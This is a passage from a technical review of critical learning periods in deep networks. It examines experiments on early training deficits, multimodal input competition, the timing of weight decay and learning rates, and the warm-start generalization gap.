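*FIRE* notes that linear networks do not lose plasticity. This also holds for the networks in the matrix experiments if plasticity means the ability to fit new data. They could still fit the second table's known entries, but they generalized worse from them.

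### How well the matrix results match the blur experiments

The experiments always put the first table at the start of training and varied only how long the network trained on it. They therefore show that a longer early deficit does more harm, but not that the same deficit would do less harm later. A later deficit might do just as much harm in this model, because the learning rate is constant and a network that had already learned the rank-5 table could presumably still acquire unwanted features from long training on the rank-10 table.

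The harmful deficit also resembles blur only loosely. Starting on a table of rank 2 or rank 5 did not raise the error on the final rank-5 table. A network with too few features makes errors on the known entries, and training to reduce those errors teaches it the missing features. Blurred photographs contain less detail than sharp ones, so moving from blurred to sharp looks more like moving from low rank to high, which was harmless here.

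The comparison is closer if networks compensate for missing detail by memorizing individual images, as Achille and colleagues suggested to explain the raised Fisher information after blur. Such a network would end the blurred phase with unnecessary features that happen to fit the training data, as the rank-10 network does.

A second matrix experiment resembles warm-starting, in which a network trains on part of a dataset before it gets the rest. The matrix stayed the same throughout, but the networks at first trained on only 1,000 of the known entries. Longer training on this subset raised the final error when the full set had 1,250 or 1,500 entries, but not when it was much larger.

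Here too, Kleinman and colleagues found more harm at greater depth. But Shin and Yun (2026), in *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion*, studied the same kind of deficit and found that deeper networks mostly avoid the damage, while depth-2 networks are vulnerable.

The argument starts with a 2×2 matrix in which only the two diagonal entries are known. A depth-2 network computes these entries from separate sets of weights, so it solves two unrelated problems and usually ends with rank 2. If a third entry then becomes known, the network fits it without returning to rank 1. A network with three or more layers has a middle layer that affects every entry, which ties the two problems together. From small random weights, this network tends to find a rank-1 solution from the diagonal entries alone, and then has no rank-2 solution to carry over when the third entry is added.

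The two results may differ because of how scarce the data were. A rank-5 table of 100 by 100 entries has 975 free parameters, so the 1,000 entries in the first phase barely determine it. Even a depth-3 network would probably learn the wrong features from so few entries, and in that case greater depth gives no protection. The results also depend on how harm is measured. Kleinman and colleagues compared each network with one of the same depth trained from scratch, and the deeper networks could show larger drops because they generalized much better when trained from scratch. A deep network can therefore show a larger drop and still fill in the table more accurately than a shallow one.

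Common training methods might also remove the extra features. Kleinman and colleagues used all the known entries at every step and describe no weight decay. *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (2023) finds that deep linear networks trained with weight decay and random batches can jump from a higher-rank solution to a lower-rank one but not back. Weight decay penalizes every feature, so a feature that doesn't improve the fit raises the loss, and the noise from random batches can cause it to be dropped. It is unclear whether such jumps would happen soon enough to matter in the experiments on changing tables.

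### Inputs that share a layer

*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, an earlier paper from the same group, uses a linear model without separate pathways to test whether disabling one sensor changes how the network learns to use another. The model has eight inputs, which stand for eight sensors, and five outputs.

With a single layer, it doesn't. For uncorrelated inputs, gradient descent changes the weight from input k to output j in proportion to

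Σ_jk − w_jk

where Σ_jk is the correlation between that input and that output in the training data. No other weight appears in the formula, so each sensor's weights develop independently.

A second layer makes the inputs depend on one another, because the network now learns features that combine several of them. A feature of strength s that starts at a₀ follows the curve

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

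where τ sets the time scale. Strong features rise early and weak ones late. Disabling a sensor changes which features exist and how strong they are, and so changes when the network learns about the remaining sensors.

In the example, the fifth output depends on the third sensor with a weight of 3 and on the eighth with a weight of 1. The third sensor also strongly affects the first output. With all sensors active, the strongest feature has a singular value of about 4.4 and contains nearly half of the eighth sensor's final weight. With the third sensor disabled, the eighth belongs to a feature with a singular value of only 1. If both features start at 0.01, then by the formula the strong one reaches half its final size after 0.7τ and the weak one after 2.3τ. Disabling the third sensor early in training therefore keeps the network from learning much about the eighth during that time, even though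 the eighth works normally.

The deep linear network eventually loses this early distortion and reaches the same solution as a single-layer network. Depth alone is therefore enough to make one sensor interfere with learning about another, though in this model the interference is temporary.

The paper reports that ordinary nonlinear networks do not unlearn such early distortions and attributes this to their highly non-convex loss, which has many hills and valleys. This can only be part of the explanation, because the loss of a deep linear network is also non-convex, as Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli point out. The networks also differ in how tightly the data constrain the input-output map. In the eight-sensor model, only one map minimizes the loss, while a network that classifies photographs can fit its training images perfectly with many maps that give different answers on new images.

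## Networks with two inputs when one is impaired early

*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* provides the evidence, from experiments with photographs and video, that ordinary networks keep an early distortion. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto built networks with two inputs, impaired one early in training, and measured how much the trained network still depended on that input.

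Real pairs of inputs, such as pictures and sound, differ in how informative they are and in how quickly a network learns from them. To avoid these differences, Kleinman and colleagues took both inputs from the same CIFAR-10 photograph. One pathway received the left half of the image and the other the right half, each 16 pixels wide. Each pathway consisted of the early layers of a ResNet-18. The network added the outputs of the two pathways and processed the sum in the remaining layers. The two halves are equally informative on average, so a lasting preference for one must come from the deficit.

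### Blurring one half of the image

For the first t₀ epochs, the right half of every image was as blurry as the images in the original CIFAR-10 experiments. The network then trained for 180 epochs with both halves sharp. The longer the blur lasted, the lower the final accuracy.

Kleinman and colleagues also wanted to know which half each unit responded to, so they defined a measure called relative source variance. Call the right half A and the left half B. To find out how much a unit's output f depends on the right half, they kept the left half fixed at one example b and swapped in right halves from many other images:

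SV(A, b) = Var(f(A, B) | B = b)

SV(B, a) is the variance when the right half stays fixed at a and the left half changes. The relative source variance compares the two:

RSV = (SV(A, b) − SV(B, a)) / (SV(A, b) + SV(B, a))

Suppose a unit's output is either 4 or 6 as the right half changes, and either 2 or 8 as the left half changes, with both values equally likely in each case. The variances are 1 and 9, so the relative source variance is (1 − 9) / (1 + 9) = −0.8, and the unit depends mostly on the left half. A unit at −1 responds only to the left half, a unit at 1 responds only to the right half, and a unit at 0 responds equally to both.

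In a network trained normally, the units in the last layer before the classifier clustered around 0. When the blur lasted long enough, they clustered around −1. Changing the right half made almost no difference to these units, even though it had been sharp for 180 epochs.

Accuracy fell much less than this shift would suggest, because the left half of a photograph is often enough to recognize the object. As in the two-pathway linear model, testing with both inputs can miss the damage.

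Kleinman and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in a form that let them test each half separately. During training, they hid each half at random 10% of the time, so that the network would also learn to answer from a single half. They then measured the usable information in the network's representation of one half as

I = log₂ 10 − L

where L is the test loss in bits. With ten equally common categories, this is about 3.3 bits for a perfect classifier and zero for one that assigns every category the same probability. After a long blur, they could no longer decode the category from the right half.

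In the linear model, a blocked pathway could still learn whatever the other pathway left unexplained. Here, the right half was the only source of information whenever the left half was hidden, so the network had an error to learn from but still failed to learn from it.

The learning rate may explain the difference. As in the original blur experiments, Kleinman and colleagues tried a rate that fell by 3% per epoch and a very small constant rate, here 0.0005. They did not test whether large steps after the blur would bring the right half back into use.

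### Two good inputs that do not belong together

In a second experiment, both halves were always sharp, but early in training they came from different photographs. Kleinman and colleagues call this a dissociation deficit and compare it to a squint, in which both eyes work but point in different directions. During this period, the network had to name the object in either the left or the right half, chosen at random, using a separate output for each. After the deficit, both halves came from the same photograph, and the network used a third output based on both.

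A long dissociation deficit left almost all units with values near either 1 or −1. This division makes sense while the halves are unrelated, but it remained after they matched again. Final accuracy also fell, but less than after blur, because both halves still contributed to the answer.

The structure of the classifier shows what such a network has lost. The classifier gives each category a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs. If every unit depends on only one half, the score has the form

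s(a, b) = g(a) + h(b)

A sum like this can add up separate clues, such as a mast on one side and a hull on the other. But it cannot represent a rule that depends on the combination. Suppose each input is 0 or 1 and the right answer is "yes" only when they match. Any score of this form satisfies

s(0, 0) + s(1, 1) = s(0, 1) + s(1, 0)

so it can't be high for both matching pairs and low for both mismatched ones. Information that exists only in the combination of two inputs is called synergistic.

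However, a value near 0 does not prove that a unit combines the inputs in this way, because a unit that adds two equally variable inputs also has a value of 0. Relative source variance can show that a unit ignores one input, but not how a unit combines both.

### Losing the motion in a video

Recognizing an object in CIFAR-10 requires little synergistic information. Kleinman and colleagues therefore turned to Kinetics, a collection of video clips of 400 human actions. They gave a vision transformer two frames from each clip, which together contain information about motion that neither frame contains alone.

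The network trained for 120 epochs. For 20 of these, the two frames came from unrelated clips, and the label belonged to one of them at random. The researchers varied when these 20 epochs occurred to test the effect of timing, which the experiments with halved photographs had not tested. Early deficits did the most harm, reducing final accuracy by up to 20% compared with a network that always received matching frames. Every network with a deficit had the same number of epochs with matching frames, so the amount of good data can't explain why timing mattered.

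Kleinman and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the importance of motion, because the network cannot make up for missing motion information by using each frame separately. Wrong labels may also have contributed. The researchers describe separate outputs for the two inputs only in the experiment with photographs. If the video network had a single output, nothing would have indicated which frame a label belonged to, so the deficit would also have meant training on noisy labels. Comparing this network with one that only ever received one frame would help show how much of the loss was due to motion.

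### Reconstructing one view from the other

If competition for the same answer causes the damage, a task that requires information from both inputs should reduce it. Kleinman and colleagues tested this by hiding 75% of the patches in the two frames and training the transformer to fill them in, without action labels. They then trained it on labelled clips for 20 epochs. The network was far more robust to early mismatched frames than the one trained on labels throughout.

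A network trained to name an action may remove most of its error using one frame, which leaves little error to drive learning from the other. In reconstruction, every hidden patch produces its own error, so learning to fill in one frame does not remove the error on the other. The visible patches of one frame also help predict the hidden patches of the other, so the network can lower its error by relating the two.

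The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reconstruction, however, because the two networks also differed in their training:

| | Training on labels | Training on reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Total length | 120 epochs | 800 epochs, then 20 with labels |
| Length of the deficit | 20 epochs | 200 epochs |
| Matching frames | 100 epochs | 600 epochs, then 20 with labels |
| Label during the deficit | From either frame at random | None |

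The deficit took up a larger share of the reconstruction run, which makes that network's robustness more impressive. But the network also had six times as many epochs to recover, and the learning rate rose again when training on labels began. Mismatched frames also corrupt the reconstruction task less, because the visible parts of a frame still help to fill in the rest.

The measurements of individual units do not fully support the explanation either. Even without a deficit, the units of the reconstruction network fell into two groups, each favouring one frame, and training on labels made them only slightly more balanced. Reconstruction may therefore protect the network without making most units respond equally to both inputs. Such a split between units is also not in itself a sign of damage.

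### Joining separately trained vision and language models

Many systems that answer questions about images combine a vision model and a language model that were trained separately. Kleinman and colleagues suggest that such systems may fail to capture synergistic information, and recommend training on all types of input together from the start.

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, provide evidence against the strongest version of this claim. They estimated how much of the information behind a model's answers came from the image alone, from the text alone, from either one, or only from the combination. They tracked these amounts during the training of LLaVA-1.5, which connects a pretrained vision model to a pretrained language model through a small network called a projector.

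Synergy stayed negligible while only the projector was trained, but rose markedly once the language model's weights were trained too. Separate pretraining therefore does not stop a model from learning to combine text and images later. Across 26 models, those with more synergy were more accurate on two of four benchmarks, with correlations of about 0.75, and lost more accuracy on these two when the researchers removed the image. But Xiu and colleagues did not compare LLaVA-1.5 with a version trained jointly from the start, which might have learned to combine the inputs better.

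Other researchers have varied when images enter training, and the strongest evidence for an early start comes from *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by a group at Meta. The group trained each model on one trillion tokens (pieces of text or images), starting with zero to 800 billion tokens of text and then switching to an equal mix of text and images. Models that got images later did worse on most visual tasks, but they also received fewer image tokens. The model that started on images latest received 100 billion, compared with 500 billion for the model that had them from the start.

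A second experiment removed this difference by giving every model 200 billion tokens of mixed training after the text phase. The layers reserved for images always started from random weights. In models with a longer text phase, these layers produced weaker outputs, and the model relied less on the image when describing or generating one. The Meta researchers call this "vision laziness". It resembles the neglected half in the split network. For these runs, they report internal measurements rather than benchmark scores, so the size of any loss in ability is unknown.

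Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025), in *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?*, found that introducing images too early can also hurt performance. They took copies of a language model with 1.4 billion weights at several points in its text training and trained each on another 28 billion tokens, a tenth of them image captions. Copies taken 80% of the way through did best, beating the fully trained model by an average of 2% on visual tasks. But the fully trained model had to restart from a low learning rate, which may account for its lower score. The earliest copies had also seen much less text, so their weaker results may just reflect poorer language skills.

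The design of Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, avoids both problems. All their models received the same total amounts of text and captions, and after a short warm-up the learning rate stayed constant. Models that started with text alone had a larger share of captions later. These are the results for models with about one billion weights, trained for 56,000 steps. Lower losses are better, and MME and GQA are tests of visual understanding:

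| Steps of text alone | Share of captions afterwards | Caption loss | Text loss | MME | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0.966 | 3.026 | 70.6% | 41.3% |
| 16,000 | 63% | 0.930 | 3.079 | 71.2% | 41.6% |
| 24,000 | 78% | 0.903 | 3.159 | 70.9% | 41.6% |
| 32,000 | 100% | 0.871 | 5.854 | 68.4% | 42.1% |

The late starters had lower caption losses, whereas lasting harm from an early phase without images should have raised them. Part of their advantage probably comes from training mostly on captions just before the test. The model that finished on captions alone became much worse at predicting text, which looks like ordinary forgetting. The advantage in caption loss was 0.159 in models with 300 million weights but 0.095 in larger models, and neither order consistently helped on the visual tests. Liew and colleagues recommend starting with both inputs, mainly because it preserves language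 ability.

All three groups used a vision model already trained on captioned images, at least in their main experiments. They therefore tested when a language model should first receive images, rather than whether the vision model should train separately.

In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models from scratch. Some had separate layers for images, while others processed image patches and text in the same layers from the first layer on. Both designs performed about equally well, though shared layers did slightly better in small models. Every model trained on both inputs from the start, so the comparison concerns where in the network the inputs meet.

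Another experiment compared training from scratch with starting from a language model that had seen more than two trillion tokens of text. The model trained from scratch needed up to 100 billion tokens of mixed data to catch up on image captions, and perhaps as many as a trillion to catch up on text and on documents that mix text with images. Long training on text alone thus gave the model an early advantage, with no sign of lasting harm to its ability to learn from images. However, the text training also uses compute, so training from scratch may take less in total.

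### Competition without a deficit

A network trained on both inputs from the start may not learn to use both. *Modality Competition* (2022) analyses a common case in which a network trained jointly on several types of input does worse than the best network trained on just one of them. Its mathematical explanation is that the inputs compete early in training, so the network learns some of them poorly even when none is impaired.

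Some newer methods try to correct this imbalance as it forms. *Adaptive Unimodal Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Acquisition* (2025) reports considerable gains from balancing how much a network learns from each input during an early "prime learning window". *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies a similar idea to networks that detect defects from colour images and depth measurements. In these networks, one input suppressed the other, even though the suppressed input worked well alone. The method uses Fisher information to identify the dominant input and slows learning from it early in training, which improved detection.

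## Regularization and learning rate early in training

Methods that balance two inputs by slowing learning from one of them early on change the training procedure rather than the data. Other training settings may also have most of their effect early. Golatkar and colleagues tested this for weight decay and data augmentation, treating missing regularization as a kind of deficit and asking whether a network can make up for it later.

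### Switching regularization on and off

The experiments used two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and All-CNN, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, usually for 200 epochs. The timing of either weight decay or data augmentation (random cropping and mirroring) was varied, while the other stayed on throughout. The varied regularizer stopped at epoch t₀ in some runs, and started at t₀ or was active only during a 50-epoch window in others. Runs in which it started late got 50 extra epochs to converge.

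Stopping either form of regularization after about epoch 100 made no measurable difference to test accuracy, and All-CNN did slightly better when it stopped at epoch 75. Starting late was costly. When weight decay began at epoch 50, the ResNet-18's error on CIFAR-10 rose from about 5% to 7%, although weight decay then stayed on for the remaining 150 epochs. The windows showed the same preference for early weight decay:

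| Weight decay active | Gain in test accuracy over no weight decay |
|---|---|
| Epochs 0 to 50 | 1.92 points |
| Epochs 25 to 75 | 1.39 points |
| Epochs 50 to 100 | 0.24 points |

The first window alone was almost as good as weight decay throughout.

The benefit of augmentation depended much less on timing. Applying it for 50 epochs helped about equally at any point in training, though in networks without batch normalization it helped most in the middle. This may be because augmentation gives the network new variants of its images whenever it is applied. The claim that regularization matters only early in training therefore fits weight decay far better than augmentation.

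### Why the final minimum does not explain the result

In the textbook view, regularization works by changing which weights minimize the loss. Weight decay amounts to adding a penalty:

L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Suppose a model has one weight and its loss is ½(w − 1)², which has its minimum at w = 1. Adding an L2 penalty of ½λw² moves the minimum to w = 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.8 for λ = 0.25. If the penalty is applied for a while and then removed, gradient descent brings w back to 1. If the penalty is added late, w still ends at 0.8. The final value of w depends only on the final setting of the penalty, because the loss has a single minimum with or without it.

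Golatkar and colleagues found that a network that loses weight decay at epoch 100 ends up like one that always had it, and a network that gains it at epoch 50 ends up like one that never had it. This reasoning predicts the opposite in both cases. A deep network can fit its training images perfectly with many different sets of weights, and they propose that early regularization steers it towards a region where most of these solutions generalize well, so it hardly matters which one it then settles on.

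They reject the simpler explanation that the network is stuck by then and late changes have no effect, because the weights kept moving. The overall size of the weights changed considerably after weight decay stopped or started. Stopping it at epoch 25 or 50 led the network to different regions, while stopping it at any point from epoch 75 on led to different endpoints within the same region. Small final weights did not explain good accuracy, since the network with the earliest window of weight decay ended with larger weights than the one with the window from epoch 25 to 75.

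The weights still changed in size, but with batch normalization, a network can rescale many of its weights without changing its outputs, so this change is weak evidence that the network could still have reached a better solution.

### Weight decay weakens as the learning rate falls

The learning rate is a more serious problem for the claim that early training is special. Weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, so it weakens as the learning rate η falls. In these experiments, η started at 0.1 and fell by 3% per epoch, so 78% of the total weight decay occurred in the first 50 epochs and less than 5% after epoch 100. Stopping weight decay at epoch 100 removes very little of it, so it is unsurprising that accuracy stayed the same.

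The three windows contain 78%, 37% and 17% of the total pull. From the second window to the third, the pull roughly halves, while the gain in accuracy falls almost sixfold. That is a steeper drop than the schedule alone would suggest, but accuracy need not rise in proportion to the pull, so this comparison can't show whether timing has an effect beyond the schedule's.

Golatkar and colleagues got similar results with a learning rate that fell tenfold every 60 epochs. That schedule is even more uneven, with 90% of weight decay's pull in the first 60 epochs. They also tried a constant learning rate of 0.001, which removes the imbalance, but test error was almost twice as high as with the other schedules, and they call the result inconclusive.

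### What a large early learning rate does

Weight decay may work partly by making steps larger relative to the weights. If so, it should help at the same times that larger steps help. The correlation between relative step size and test accuracy was 0.96 over the first 100 epochs but 0.85 over the last 100. The network with weight decay from epoch 50 to 100 took larger relative steps for most of training than the one with the earliest window, but was less accurate. Golatkar and colleagues conclude that larger steps help only if they come early.

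The effect of a large initial learning rate had already puzzled researchers. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a starting rate of either 0.1 or 0.01. The smaller rate gave better training and test accuracy until epoch 60, when both rates dropped. After that, the network that had started with the larger rate generalized better.

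Their explanation is that the learning rate changes the order in which a network learns patterns. They analysed a two-layer network trained on data with two kinds of pattern. One kind is simple to fit but noisy, so the network needs many examples to learn it well. The other is more intricate but hardly varies, so the network can memorize it from a few examples. For instance, 20% of the examples might contain only the noisy pattern, 20% only the memorizable one, and 60% both.

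With a small learning rate, the network quickly memorizes the intricate pattern. It then correctly classifies the 60% of examples that contain both patterns, so they no longer produce much error to learn from. That leaves only 20% of the data for learning the noisy pattern. With a large rate, the updates are too noisy for the network to hold the precise weights that memorization needs. It learns the noisy pattern first, from 80% of the data, and memorizes the intricate one after the rate drops. As in the two-pathway linear model, what the network learns first removes the error that would have driven it to learn something else.

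To test this on photographs, Li and colleagues added an easily memorized 7-by-7-pixel patch to most CIFAR-10 images. About 16% of the training images showed only the patch, 64% showed both the patch and the photograph, and 20% had no patch. With a small learning rate, the network learned the patch almost at once and reached 70% accuracy on unaltered photographs, compared with about 83% for a network trained at the same rate without patches. With a large rate, the network did not learn the patch until the rate fell at epoch 30.

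Adding random noise inside the network early in training also repaired some of the harm from a small learning rate, raising accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 by 4.7%. This supports the idea that noise prevents early memorization. However, the experiments compared a rate that starts large with one that stays small throughout, so they do not show that the large steps had to come first.

The early learning rate also affects the curvature of the region the network enters, because curvature tends to rise only until the steps start to overshoot. Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, call this moment the break-even point. Networks with larger steps reach it sooner. In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the largest curvature peaked at 26 with a learning rate of 0.1 and at 211 with 0.01. These peaks are close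 to the limit of 2 divided by the learning rate (20 and 200).

Gradient noise and curvature peaked early, at around 60% training accuracy. But the networks in this comparison differed in learning rate for the whole run, not just before the break-even point, and the study did not test how curvature affected generalization.

"Early" can also refer to a much shorter phase. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* used pruning, which removes the smallest weights from a trained network, to find out how soon training produces weights that a smaller network can build on. It reset the remaining weights of a ResNet-20 to their values from an earlier step and retrained them. Resetting them to their random starting values did not restore full accuracy, but resetting them to step 500, just over one epoch in, was enough for a network with 17% of the original weights to match the full network. Resetting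 to steps later than 2,000, about five epochs in, brought almost no further benefit. This phase is far shorter than the critical periods for blur or weight decay, so there is little reason to assume that one event ends them all.

### Using layer rotation to save computation

If a compute-intensive training method helps only early, stopping it at the right moment saves computation. Fukase and colleagues look for this moment in the curve of layer rotation, their measure of how far the weights have turned since the start of training. They scale both the rotation and the number of epochs to range from 0 to 1, then fit a straight line to the curve over five epochs at a time. They mark the end of the critical period when the line's angle drops below 45 degrees, meaning the weights are turning more slowly than their average for the whole run. If the scaling uses the largest rotation reached in the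 run, anyone applying the rule during training has to estimate that value in advance.

To check the 45-degree rule, they trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with three randomly altered copies of every image per epoch, and cut this to one copy at a different epoch in separate runs, covering every possible epoch. Cutting at epoch 24 was nearly as good as cutting much later, and the rule gave the same epoch. With a ResNet-50 on five datasets, the method saved 49% to 66% of training time. Accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +1.0 points on four of them but fell by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100.

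The flips, crops, rotations and shifts continued to the end of training, so the experiment did not test what happens when augmentation stops. An epoch with three differently altered copies of each image amounts to three ordinary epochs, so the experiment mainly shows when extra training steps stop being worthwhile. The extra copies added only about one percentage point of accuracy.

Fukase and colleagues also found that data seen late in training can substantially affect accuracy. In one experiment, they trained on a random 1% of the training set in each epoch after the early period. Restoring the full set for the final epoch raised accuracy by up to 2 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 11 points on CIFAR-100.

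### Early weight decay in language models

The effect of timing is easier to isolate in language models, because their learning rate can stay constant for most of training. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) kept it constant for the first 90% of training and applied weight decay during a window lasting 10% of training. Early and late windows then shrink the weights by the same factor, unlike in the image experiments.

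Timing still mattered. In models with 162 million, 405 million and 1.4 billion weights, a window at the very start gave a lower final loss than either no weight decay or the best constant amount they tried. The same window starting 60% of the way through gave a higher loss than both. In one set of runs with the smallest model, these were the changes in final loss compared with no weight decay:

| Start of the window | Change in loss (nats) |
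|---|---|
| 0% of training | −0.018 |
| 20% of training | −0.024 |
| 60% of training | +0.006 |

Loss is measured in nats when it is computed with the natural logarithm. A drop of 0.024 nats means the model gives the correct next token about 2.4% more probability on average.

The late window also leaves less time for recovery. Arefin and colleagues compared models with 405 million weights after equal amounts of further training. The late window was still harmful, although the further training after it included the final drop in learning rate. The two early windows switched order, so the best starting point depends on how much training follows.

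The benefit of early weight decay can take until long after the decay stops to appear. In a model with 1.4 billion weights, weight decay was applied during the first 44% of training. When it stopped, the loss was 0.26 nats higher than without it, a large gap. The model caught up only after 73% of training and finished with a loss 0.028 nats lower.

Arefin and colleagues traced most of the gain to the size of the weights. They used Muon, an optimizer that keeps the size of each update roughly fixed, so smaller weights mean larger relative steps. In the 1.4-billion-weight model, the main weight matrices were 12% to 16% of their normal size when weight decay stopped and still 60% to 66% at the end of training. In the smallest model, they rescaled the weights of a network trained without weight decay to match the size of a treated network's weights at the end of the window. This gave it 96% of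 the treated network's eventual gain. Rescaling the treated network's weights to the untreated network's size removed 97% of the gain. In the 405-million-weight model, the figures were 91% and 71%.

That explains how a temporary setting can have a lasting effect, but not why timing matters, since a late window of weight decay shrinks the weights just as much and does harm. The effect also depends on the optimizer or its settings. With AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately, an early window helped at 162 million weights but raised the loss at 405 million. Most configurations were run only once. On question-answering and similar tests, early weight decay had no clear advantage over constant weight decay at 405 million or 1.4 billion weights, but it improved average accuracy at 3.4 billion.

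A less abrupt approach is to let weight decay fade. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, cite the image experiments as a motivation for this. They compared a constant strength of ω/T with

λ(t) = ω / (T/10 + t)

where t is the current step, T the total number of steps and ω a constant. The fading version starts ten times as strong as the constant one and ends about 9% weaker. It reached the same loss with about 10% less computation, in models with up to 2.6 billion weights. This supports stronger weight decay early on, but since weight decay never stopped, it does not show that late weight decay is useless.

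These results also concern a different kind of benefit from the one in image classifiers. The image networks were trained on the same photographs 200 times and fit them almost perfectly with or without regularization, but regularization improved their accuracy on new images. Language models are often trained on each text only once, so there is much less of a gap between their performance on training text and new text for regularization to reduce. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary language models with one billion weights gained nothing from weight decay in a single pass over 96 billion tokens. When the models made 96 passes over one billion tokens, leaving out weight decay severely worsened their loss on new text. The repeated-pass case is closer to the image experiments, but the study did not vary when weight decay was active.

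Researchers disagree about how much constant weight decay helps, even in ordinary pretraining. *AlphaDecay* (2025) found that it clearly improved predictions in models with 60 million to one billion weights. The disagreement may be partly due to run length. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), a weight decay of 0.5 usually beat 0.1 in shorter runs, but not in the longest one.

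### Late learning rates in language models

The length of the learning rate's final fall can determine whether an early benefit shows up in the final loss. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the learning rate stayed constant and then fell. A model with constant weight decay finished with a higher loss than one without when the fall took up the last 10% of training, but with a lower loss when it took up the last 30%. The paper attributes this to weight decay keeping relative steps large, which helps the model learn early but also adds noise that disappears only during a long enough phase of small steps.

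Some parts of a language model can benefit from smaller steps early in training. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) slowed early learning only in the upper-layer weights that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. In a model with 270 million weights, this lowered the final loss from 3.290 to 3.274. Halving the learning rate of every weight throughout training raised the loss to 3.447, so the improvement did not come from correcting a learning rate that was too high overall.

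The late phase of training also affects what a model can learn afterwards. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models with one and eight billion weights. Models whose learning rate never fell could perform worse at the end of pretraining, but did better after further training on examples of good answers. Lowering the rate had led the other models into more sharply curved regions of the loss landscape.

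Strong weight decay can involve the same trade-off. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) use "plasticity" to mean how well a pretrained model performs on a new task after training on it. For a one-billion-weight model pretrained on 140 tokens per weight, a weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after training on reasoning tasks. They varied the strength of weight decay but not its timing, so it remains open whether a model would adapt as well if weight decay were turned off late in pretraining.

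## Warm-starting and the generalization gap

Early training on too little data can do lasting harm, even when the data are clean. This matters in practice because data often arrive gradually. A company that retrains an image classifier whenever users upload new photographs could save computation by warm-starting, or starting from the previous model's weights instead of random ones. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that a warm-started network is usually less accurate on new images than a network trained from random weights on the same full dataset, a shortfall called the warm-start gap.

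### Training on half the images first

Ash and Adams held back a random third of the images for testing and split the rest into two halves. They trained a network on the first half until it converged, then on both halves together. The control trained on both halves from random weights. These are the accuracies on held-out CIFAR-10 images:

| Model and optimizer | First half only | Both halves, random start | Both halves, warm start |
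|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 41.7% | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 70.5% | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Three-layer fully connected network, SGD | 37.2% | 39.0% | 37.4% |
| Three-layer fully connected network, Adam | 36.0% | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Logistic regression, SGD | 37.9% | 40.5% | 39.6% |
| Logistic regression, Adam | 31.8% | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The warm-started ResNet fit its training images as well as the control did, so the gap is only in generalization. After a warm start, the fully connected network gained almost nothing from the second half of the images, although the same images added 2 to 3 points when a network had them from the beginning. Warm-starting barely hurt logistic regression, which has only one layer. Its loss has a single minimum, so the starting point matters little if training runs long enough.

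The gap varied by dataset. For a ResNet trained with Adam, it was 6.4 points on CIFAR-100 but only 0.1 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. It was also larger when the first phase used a smaller share of the images. A first phase of only a few epochs on half the images was enough to lower the network's final accuracy.

These accuracies are low for a ResNet-18, which can reach about 95% on CIFAR-10. The main experiments used no data augmentation, a constant learning rate of 0.001, and fewer training images than usual. Ash and Adams therefore also tried learning rates up to 0.1 and smaller batches. Some warm-started networks then matched the control, but they took about as long to train as a network with random weights. Their final weights also had little correlation with their starting weights, so they had in effect trained from scratch. Weight decay did not close the gap.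 The strongest amount tested raised the control to 72.7% and the warm-started network only to 63.9%.

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, help explain why the learning rate matters so much. They trained small ResNets on CIFAR-10 from random weights of different sizes. With plain SGD and a starting learning rate of 0.001, every network fit over 99.5% of its training images, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% to 58.6% as the initial weights got larger. Training for 5,000 epochs did not narrow this range. With a rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and augmentation, the differences vanished and test accuracy was 94.2%.

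By their estimate, the noise in SGD erases traces of the starting weights at a rate proportional to η²/b, where η is the learning rate and b is the batch size. One step at a learning rate of 0.1 therefore erases the same amount as 10,000 steps at 0.001, which is why extra epochs at the low rate achieve so little. This shows that settings like those of Ash and Adams preserve the influence of the starting weights. It does not prove that better settings would remove the warm-start gap, because the networks started from random weights.

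Dohare and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on five CIFAR-100 categories, then added five more at a time until it had all 100, always keeping the earlier images. They used augmentation, weight decay and momentum, and reset the learning rate to 0.1 at the start of each of the 20 stages. Until about 40 categories, the warm-started network did better than one trained from scratch on the same categories. After that it fell behind, and with all 100 it was 5% less accurate. This standard recipe seems to prevent the generalization gap over a few warm starts but not over a long series of them, at least when each one adds new categories.

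### Gradients from old and new images

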